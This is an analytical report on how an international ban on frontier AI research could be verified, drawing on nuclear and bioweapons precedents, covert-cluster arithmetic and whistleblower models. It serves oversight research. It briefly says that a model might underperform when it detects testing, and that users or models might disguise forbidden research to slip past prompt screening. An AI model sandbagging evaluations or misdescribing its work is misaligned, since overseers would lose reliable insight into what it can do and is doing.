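| Check | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and inspectors on site | In routine use at nuclear facilities | Can't show what a chip is computing |
| Slow connections between chips | Possible with existing equipment | Fails if training methods adapt |
| Energy accounting | Measured on A100 chips | Could miss large training runs |
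| Built-in chip readings | Tested on nine chip models | Operator can falsify them |
| Outside power probe | Tested on one H200 | Unproven on large clusters |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs development | Can't find work missing from the log |
| Review of training code | Could begin soon, once there is an approved list | Can't see training on hidden chips |
| Approved models only | Needs development | Chips can't yet reliably prove which model they run |

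The checks are much stronger together than any one of them is alone. To hide training on declared chips, an operator would have to match the energy use, disguise the pattern, falsify the log and pass random reruns. But researchers have mostly tested the tools separately, and only on small numbers of chips. If the verification body applied Article VII strictly before the tools were ready, it might have to keep many data centres switched off or station many inspectors in them.

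### What eight chips could do

A hidden project might not need a declared data centre. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to carry out 10^24 FLOP, so eight would take about four years. The draft assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half their theoretical speed, which is about as fast as using 16-bit numbers at full speed.

Now suppose the project finds a method that needs only a tenth of the compute. It can match the capability of the original 10^24 FLOP run with 10^23 FLOP, which takes eight H100s 146 days. A method that needs only a thirtieth would take seven weeks. The project never uses a declared cluster, so there is no approval request, code review or power reading to reveal it.

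Owning the eight chips would be legal, since the draft leaves 16 unmonitored. The project would have a duty to report the run, but it could ignore that duty. Scher and colleagues say the verification body might have to reduce the permitted cluster to eight H100-equivalents, but a cluster of exactly eight would still comply.

The model would be about as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP using the original methods, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. So this doesn't mean that eight chips could soon produce superintelligence. Finding a tenfold improvement takes about two years at the threefold annual rate, and the project would also need chips for its experiments. A scale-dependent improvement might help much less in a training run this small.

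### When AI systems do the research

Two years may be too long an estimate if AI systems do much of the research. By late 2026 the leading companies were reporting rapid automation of their own work, although outsiders can't fully check their figures. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

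In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

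These companies gain from appearing to be ahead, and the share of code that a model writes is weak evidence of who had the ideas. Still, the figures weaken an assumption in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it wasn't obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence.

If models can do useful AI research, inspectors need to know what people ask them to do. Software could read the requests, the models' answers and their use of tools, and report signs of forbidden research, such as a model designing and testing a new optimiser. AI companies already screen how people use their products, for instance to find users trying to make biological weapons. Scher thinks they could fairly easily screen for AI research too. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder.

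Most people would probably object less to screening AI models' requests and outputs than to interviews and polygraphs. A model has no family life or career to protect, as far as anyone knows, and inspectors can examine everything it writes without watching anyone at home. But people write many of the requests, which may include medical questions, business plans or private letters, so the screening would have to be automatic and report only possible violations. It would also miss some violations, because users or the models themselves might describe forbidden work as something harmless. A stricter rule could forbid general models from running long research projects on their own without a registered plan, but this would hinder some legal science.

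Screening works only on chips that the verification body monitors. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone with a copy could run it unscreened on a small private cluster. Open models are the easiest to obtain because their developers have published the parameters. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were openly available. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the open models already released, so the draft limits only further training.

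Governments can still slow the spread of newer models by stopping companies from publishing the parameters of models that are good at AI research and by requiring better security against theft. The closest precedent for a shared rule on a type of software is from 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled exports. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a determined and well-funded state, so secrecy would work better against small groups than against a government's own project.

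Timing matters more here than for most of the other checks. Inspectors can put a meter on a data centre after an agreement begins, but they can't recall a model that people have already copied. If, before any agreement, companies release models that can do AI research, violators will need only chips and a copy to do banned research. Governments that may want a ban later have reason to restrict such releases now, even though this would also take useful tools away from academics and small companies.

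### Unexplained gains in capability

Article XIII of the MIRI draft provides a basis for the outside evaluations that Scher proposes for declared laboratories. It lets the verification body test any model from a declared run. The body's staff would do the tests at its own facilities or in monitored clusters, and other countries might receive a summary but not the model. The tests are mainly meant to show whether the training limits and research rules are still strict enough, but they could also reveal a suspicious jump in capability.

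To recognise a jump, the verification body would need to know what permitted methods can achieve. It could train reference models of several sizes with methods from the approved list and record their scores. If a company then declared a run of 10^23 FLOP and its model did as well as a reference model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the company would need to explain the result. The cause could be a much better algorithm or a training run ten times larger than declared.

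But the company might have done nothing wrong. Somebody may have found a better way to prompt the model, which the draft doesn't restrict. Scher and colleagues expect that such discoveries could make even old models do much better on some tests. The model may have used more computation on each answer, or its training text may have contained some of the test questions. Or the company might have been lucky, since the results of training are hard to predict.

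Inspectors could rule out several of these explanations without accusing anyone. They could write new questions, give the model and the reference models the same prompts and the same computation per answer, and repeat the tests. If the gap remained, they would have good reason to examine the code and data more closely and rerun part of the training. The company might have a lawful explanation nobody had thought of, and its work could lead to a new entry on the approved list.

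Ordinary scores don't prove compliance either, because a model that detects it is being tested might perform worse than it would in normal use. A company could also submit a weak model and keep a better one for itself. And if a project is entirely secret, the verification body will have no model to test.

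## Searching for hidden projects

Inspectors can't review a secret AI project's code or test its models until somebody discovers that the project exists. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, because a project could use them for experiments and to run AI systems that think up new methods and write the code.

Article X of the MIRI draft leaves most of the searching to governments. They may use "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. No party may interfere with another's means or deliberately hide activities from them, a rule that Scher and colleagues borrowed from the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. A division of the verification body would collect what governments found. Scher and colleagues think the body doesn't need its own spies, since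 any government that fears superintelligence already has reason to watch its rivals.

### Chips without a known owner

The search for chips can start with sales records, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect more work would identify the owners of most of the others and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, and those it had located held 15% of the total.

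Sales records are less useful when chips are smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling had probably significantly undermined American limits on China's access to advanced AI. Article VI of the draft would make smuggling harder by tracking every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Inspectors would then mainly have to find chips hidden before the agreement began.

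Satellites can find the largest data centres by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller facilities. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the time each facility would need, running at full speed, to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | 28 hours |
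| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

Software that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

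These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has estimated how much hardware a government could divert under Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began a competent effort one year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without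 giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000.

According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their range is still useful for comparison, because even its lower end is more than a thousand times the size of the cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

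### Intelligence on people and organisations

Satellites could not detect research that uses eight chips or fewer, so agencies would also have to watch people. They could start with organisations and researchers known to have the right skills. Scher suggests intercepting communications, looking for chip rentals and unusual hiring in financial records, and talking to people close to the suspects. If there were no suspects, agencies would have to search as they have for secret weapons programmes, but with fewer physical clues.

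Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to learn how capable a secret project's models are. They also consider breaking into the project's computers, a method they estimate is one to three years away.

AI may change the search for hidden projects. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. AI may also help counterintelligence services predict where a foreign officer will operate. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's cooperation, so governments may not yet have adequate methods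 for this.

Intelligence from member states has prompted important nuclear investigations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used their satellite images and documents to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Intelligence also led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which refused in 1993 and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was informative, but inspectors still didn't learn what was inside the sites.

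Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector's account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which he later admitted he had invented. A false report of a secret AI project could be equally dangerous, because Article XII of the draft allows governments to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort.

Agencies can find people who break the rules openly without using spies. Scher expects some violators to publish their results for ideological reasons or to organise events, and searching the scientific literature, as the IAEA routinely does, would work well here. A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue, as it was in 1942 when a Soviet physicist noticed that American papers were missing, but a general ban on publication would make such gaps normal.

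### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

A participant who comes forward may reveal things that satellites can't detect. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, as well as their families and close associates. Governments may not dismiss, threaten or prosecute them, and non-disclosure agreements don't apply. The parties must offer asylum and arrange safe travel. Scher and colleagues included these protections because neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection rules protect informants from their own governments.

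The ban on prosecution seems to cover people who report a project they worked on. This matters because the people with the best evidence will often have broken the law.

Another part of Article X could put informants in danger. The verification body must keep their identities secret, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese state project, her government would be entitled to read the report. Even without her name, the report might identify her by including details that only five people knew. Unless the parties add an exception to the sharing rule, informants would be safer going directly to a foreign government.

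American law has used asylum for similar purposes. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it might need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers explicitly.

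Paying whistleblowers is more controversial. Scher's model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a secret state project would pay no fine, so the parties would have to fund rewards in advance. Scher and colleagues left payments out of the draft because governments might see them as bribes to betray one's country.

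An informant also has to convince people. In the discussion of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about AI companies automating their research in secret, one commenter argued that a whistleblower would need proof, such as a model's outputs, activity logs or a lot of internal correspondence. Taking such files increases the risk of being caught. The verification body could reduce this risk by telling potential informants in advance what evidence it needs, which might be as little as a building's address and the serial numbers of a few chips.

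### Searching a suspected site

Once there is a suspect, investigators can search offices, files and computers. Scher thinks they would often find written records, because research is difficult and people write down their ideas. National police might be too lenient and foreign police too intrusive, so he suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants.

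A government that suspects a site in another country could request a challenge inspection under Article X. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting country and the host would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

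Twenty inspections are too few to search thousands of data centres at random, but they could be enough if intelligence narrowed the list. If a government had 20 suspected sites, each with an independent 10% chance of hiding a violation, inspecting all of them would give an 88% chance of finding at least one violation, provided inspectors recognised what they saw.

A more serious problem is that the draft requires its Executive Council to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it, and the accused country can't refuse. Adopting this rule would remove the veto, but the two governments might then refuse to sign.

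No country has yet demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. A government that demands one and finds nothing loses credibility and may face a demand in return. It might also have to reveal how it learned about the site. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, but the lack of inspections doesn't show whether it did.

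AI research would be harder to inspect than chemical production. Chemical weapons can leave residues that a laboratory can detect long afterwards, but a research team could erase its code in minutes and walk out with a copy on a memory stick that guards might miss. Removing thousands of chips through a watched gate would be much harder, and the team would have to explain an empty hall with a large power supply. Challenge inspections are therefore better suited to finding an undeclared data centre than to proving that ten people in an office did forbidden research.

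Scher also proposes undercover operations. Police could pose as recruiters for a secret project to find researchers willing to join, or as customers to find owners willing to rent out chips illegally. This would also make it harder for real secret projects to recruit, because researchers who received an offer couldn't be sure who had sent it. But if one government ran such an operation in another country, it would look like espionage and could damage trust in the agreement.

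The table matches the tools to the three kinds of violator that Scher considers. The judgements are rough, and those in the last two columns are based on the host government cooperating.

| Tool | Secret state project | Established company | Academics and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Valuable, but they need asylum | Strong, since their government can protect them | Weak, since few people know |
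| Intelligence gathering | Probably the main way to discover it | Useful alongside auditors | Hard to know whom to watch |
| Sales and financial records | Good for large clusters, weak for chips hidden early | Strong | Weak, since small clusters are legal |
| Open literature | A few indirect clues | Some clues from papers and hiring | Strong if they publish |
| Search warrants | Weak, since the state can obstruct them | Strong | Strong once there is a suspect |
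| Challenge inspections | Strong if the location is known | Rarely needed | Too slow and too few |
| Undercover operations | Risky | Useful for illegal chip rentals | Strong |

### The chance that somebody talks

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret, how long they must keep it and how likely each is to talk.

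If each participant has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^(people × years). For a project of 10 people that lasts three years, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. For 100 people over the same period, it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the available evidence points to much lower rates. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders exposed. They were the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. The estimates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. The table uses these estimates in the same formula for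 a three-year project.

| Yearly chance that one person talks | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.7% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

At Grimes's rates, a project of 100 people would probably survive for three years without a leak. Grimes's own formula gives slightly different results because it caps the average number of leaks at one a year. At the 1% rate, it gives a 25% chance of a leak within three years for 10 people and 85% for 100. The difference is negligible at the lower rates.

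Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favour the people keeping the secret. For PRISM he assumed that all 30,000 employees of the agency knew, although he thought the real number was probably much lower. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a leak rate a hundred times higher, about 0.04%. But he could use only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower the average. His three cases therefore don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than his estimates.

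He also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but two of his own cases suggest otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the forensic scandal became public. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. Letting informants report directly to the verification body would help, because it would give them a channel outside the organisation.

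The model is memoryless, so a participant is no more likely to talk in year ten than in year one, as Grimes explained when he reused it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. AI researchers might behave differently, because a participant who came to believe that the project could kill everyone would have an unusually strong reason to report it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* similarly suggests that the risk of a leak grows with both the importance of the development and the number of people who know about it. But a government could choose loyal participants, restrict their travel and threaten their families.

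### How long the Soviet programme stayed hidden

The published estimates for AI cover how much hardware a covert project could hide, but not how many years it could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed the risk of secret AI projects, and how governments could detect them, among the questions that still needed research. The best evidence on duration comes from older secret projects, above all the Soviet biological weapons programme.

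The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and expanded its programme anyway, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the argument lasted more than a decade. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and described much more of the programme.

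The programme therefore survived for 14 years after the treaty took effect, although Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people. If all of them had known its purpose and had a 1% chance each year of telling the West, about 300 would have come forward every year. Grimes's method gives a minimum yearly chance of about 0.00017% per person, less than half his lowest estimate. The real figure was probably higher, because many employees knew only their own part of the work. However, very few could travel abroad, which made it harder to tell the West.

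Defectors eventually revealed research that satellites couldn't. But they needed a way out of the country and a government willing to listen, and even a deadly accident hadn't settled the matter. Those verifying an AI ban would have much less time. After four years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, sixteen chips might need only days for a forbidden training run.

Inspections might have shortened the delay, but governments have not agreed to them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch violators and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence programmes. Opponents of inspections at AI laboratories could make the same argument.

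### Replacing people with AI systems

AI systems that can do research would reduce the number of people who have to keep the secret. If they did nine tenths of the work in the 100-person project, 10 people would remain, and the chance of exposure in the 1% example would fall from 95% to 26%. If three people could run it, the chance would be about 9%. Automation could also lower the chance by shortening the project, because people would have less time to change their minds. If ten people finished in one year instead of three, the chance would be about 10%.

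The replacement systems need chips, which inspectors can also look for. But these systems could run on small clusters, which are the hardest to find through sales records and satellites. A project might therefore become harder to detect through its people before its hardware became easier to detect.

Outsiders such as electricians, chip sellers and landlords may still notice an undeclared data centre, and Article X protects them if they report it. Telling them what to look for would help, since an electrician who doesn't know that a cluster is illegal has no reason to report it. Such reports would not help find eight chips that somebody bought legally and put in an office.

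### What criminal penalties would change

Most researchers would probably never join a secret project. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He reasons that people obey laws partly because they fear detection and punishment, that the research would carry a strong social stigma, and that investors would withdraw money from work that could lead to prosecution.

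He calls the guess speculative because it depends heavily on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the law. Since the MIRI draft leaves penalties to each government, one country might imprison violators while another fined them lightly, and the remaining research might move to the second country. No earlier ban offers a close comparison, since none has covered such a large and well-paid field of civilian work.

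If the guess is right, algorithmic progress would slow greatly. If progress is proportional to effort, and the compute needed for a given capability would otherwise fall threefold each year, then with a tenth of the effort the compute needed would fall by only about 10% a year. Four years of progress would take 40. However, researchers often duplicate one another's work, so cutting their number by nine tenths may slow progress by less than that. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, four years of progress would take about 13.

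The danger also depends on who the remaining researchers are, which the total does not show. One to ten per cent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies is 50 to 500 people. That many scattered amateurs might achieve little, but a state project of the same size could be far more dangerous, because the group that Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier development probably numbers only in the hundreds.

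Criminal law offers little protection against a project that the government itself has ordered. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare participation in such a project a serious offence, even for people following orders, and encourage people to report it. He cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. A leader who planned to cheat could make the same declaration, but it would give subordinates a reason to refuse and make a later denial more embarrassing.

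### Nuclear rules that cover research

Nuclear inspectors have some experience with research that involves no nuclear material. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA developed stronger inspection rules called the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts the protocol must give the location and a general description of any nuclear fuel cycle research that its government funds, authorises or controls, even if the work uses no uranium or plutonium. It must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment.

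Inspectors can visit declared research sites to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, but they are not allowed to check every declaration routinely. The protocol also leaves out theoretical and basic scientific research, so a physicist who only does calculations generally has nothing to declare.

The duty to declare can make a government examine its own laboratories. In 2004, while South Korea was preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it reported that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. An AI ban could benefit in the same way, particularly where laboratories had hidden work from their governments. But the South Korean experiments involved uranium, so inspectors could test equipment and samples, whereas erased AI experiments would leave inspectors much less to examine. The exemption for theory would also leave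 a bigger gap in an AI ban, since a purely mathematical paper can be forbidden research.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer to banning research outright. Section T of its first annex forbade Iran to develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also restricted certain detonation systems, high-speed cameras and neutron sources that could help in designing a bomb. Simulations are harder for inspectors to find than this equipment because they can run on an ordinary computer in any building.

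The parties then disagreed about whether the IAEA could check Section T. In 2017 its director general, Yukiya Amano, said publicly that his agency's tools were limited because Section T, unlike other sections, didn't commit Iran to declare relevant activities or give inspectors access. Russia maintained that the agency had no mandate to verify the section, while the United States insisted that inspectors had to be able to check it. The agency later reported that it was verifying Section T along with Iran's other commitments, but outsiders couldn't learn from this how it could rule out a simulation on an undeclared computer.

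In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Its evidence included information from member states, and it described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. Intelligence can therefore expose research that consists of little more than software, but it may take years and reveal only part of the work.

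The negotiators could have avoided some of the dispute over Section T by specifying which computers Iran had to declare, what records it had to keep and when inspectors could question its scientists. Refusing any of these would then at least have been a clear breach, though inspectors still could not have found every hidden simulation. Article IX of the MIRI draft is also loosely worded and could lead to the same dispute.

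## Controlling publication: the record of nuclear secrecy

A government that can't find a hidden project can still try to limit what the project learns from others by controlling publication. A team with eight chips can test only a few ideas of its own, but it can read every paper and download every program that other researchers publish. The United States has tried to restrict scientific publication since 1940, first in nuclear physics and later in cryptography. The historian Alex Wellerstein covers the nuclear controls in *Restricted Data* (2021), named after the legal category for nuclear secrets.

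### Reviewing papers, code and models

Scher proposes that organisations and people who do controlled research send their results to the verification body before publishing them. Software would screen the submissions for forbidden methods. Reviewers could then clear a paper, ask the author to remove a passage, or withhold the whole paper and store it securely.

The reviewing workload looks manageable. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 21,500 submissions in 2025. If software flagged 5% of them and an expert needed two days for each, about ten experts could review them in a year. Mistakes are a bigger worry, because nobody can take back a published method. If 1% of the papers contained a forbidden method and the software caught 90% of those, more than 20 would still appear in print.

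Code is harder to review than papers because programmers often work in public repositories and change them many times a day. Scher accepts that this practice would have to end for high-risk work. Researchers could keep such projects private and submit each finished release for review, but reviewers would have to read small releases as carefully as large ones, because a new optimiser can be a few dozen lines in an otherwise ordinary program.

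A review of a model release would have to cover both what the model can do and how its developers trained it. Anyone who downloads the parameters can see the network's layout, train the model further and use its answers as training data for another model. Reviewers would therefore test the model's skill at AI research before release, though the results would be uncertain, and compare the training code with the approved list.

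The system would catch honest researchers who misjudged their own work but would do little to stop someone from posting a method anonymously. It would also collect the withheld ideas in one place. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would both work in the verification body, so papers judged too dangerous to publish would go to the two governments best able to use them.

### Physicists who censored themselves

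The nearest precedent for voluntary review began with uranium fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which can drive a power station or a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct how physicists tried to keep fission results out of print.

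The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By the end of March, Szilard and his friends planned for physicists to send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, and for the journals to delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

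Leading British physicists supported the plan, and so did several American laboratories. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members doubted that everyone would comply, and they feared losing credit for their discoveries and the money to develop nuclear power. They had also seen a mistaken press report that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed the group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The paper helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

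A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, when Germany was defeating France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the others. The government took no part. Within weeks the group controlled all American publication on fission.

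Szilard had already got several important papers held back, and one of the withheld results probably mattered a great deal. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project was also small and divided, and its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, asked for very little money.

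Censorship was possible partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. AI researchers can post a paper online without asking any editor. The physicists' ideas for compensating authors would be easier to copy. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists who had to keep quiet before they were established. A verification body could likewise give the author of a withheld AI paper a dated certificate and some money, which would make publishing elsewhere less tempting.

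### What the missing papers revealed

The lack of published research was itself a clue to secret work. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an officer, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Others could have noticed too, since Time reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

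Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have decided the matter. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gives more weight to intelligence. In October 1941 a spy in London passed along the British report on the feasibility of a bomb, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. The Germans were approaching the city, and the intelligence chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. After a separate report about German work reached Stalin, he ordered a small project in September 1942.

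Flyorov's inference is a discouraging precedent for verifying a research ban. He took the absence of papers as a sign that research had gone secret, and a government that saw AI papers disappear after an agreement could conclude the same about its rival. If both governments had banned publication, neither could tell whether the other's research had stopped or gone secret without the inspections and intelligence that the publication ban was supposed to supplement.

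Censorship also came too late to hide the basic science. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a Soviet physicist, told the defence commissar that a chain reaction was possible, drawing most of his evidence from papers published abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Two of his colleagues calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of material. According to Holloway, they relied heavily on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, who had wondered whether to publish it.

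A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project more than anything else after 1945. Spies had delivered detailed information on the American bomb, but in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its ore. It first tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. Nuclear secrecy thus protected knowledge that a country could use only after an enormous industrial effort. By contrast, a stolen AI algorithm can run at once on chips its new owner already has, and thousands of people already know most of the methods behind today's models.

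### "Born secret"

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary censorship with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category covering all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the government had cleared it for publication. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The 1954 act kept the born-secret rule but let companies see some of the data, because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry.

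Scher and colleagues use the doctrine as a precedent for Article VIII. The government has rarely applied it in public to people who had no access to official secrets. But according to a correction by the Federation of American Scientists, Department of Energy officials told the group that they had classified at least one private technique for enriching uranium with lasers besides SILEX, a process developed by an Australian company. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, told anyone who had demonstrated a new way to separate isotopes to report it and receive instructions on secrecy. The MIRI draft's channel for accidental discoveries would work in much the same way.

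KMS Fusion is an example of a private company entering such a field. Laser fusion uses a laser to compress a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, which resembles the way a hydrogen bomb works. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist and former government contractor, thought he had made it work on paper, and the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel backed him. When Brueckner told the government in October of that year, officials ordered both men to stop at once (Scienceline (2015)). The officials suspected that Brueckner was making money from knowledge he had gained on secret contracts.

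The commission later let the company continue, Brueckner recalled in an AIP oral history interview. His patent applications then helped push the government to declassify some of its early work on laser fusion in the 1970s, according to Inverse. The government kept other parts secret until December 1993, although scientists in Japan and Germany were working on the same problem (Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994)).

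In a 2014 post on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein observed that nuclear secrecy had required an absolute legal distinction between peaceful and military technology, and that laser fusion blurred it. General-purpose AI blurs that distinction more. A researcher who left a frontier laboratory for a hospital would find it hard, as Brueckner did, to prove that a new idea did not draw on what she had learned before.

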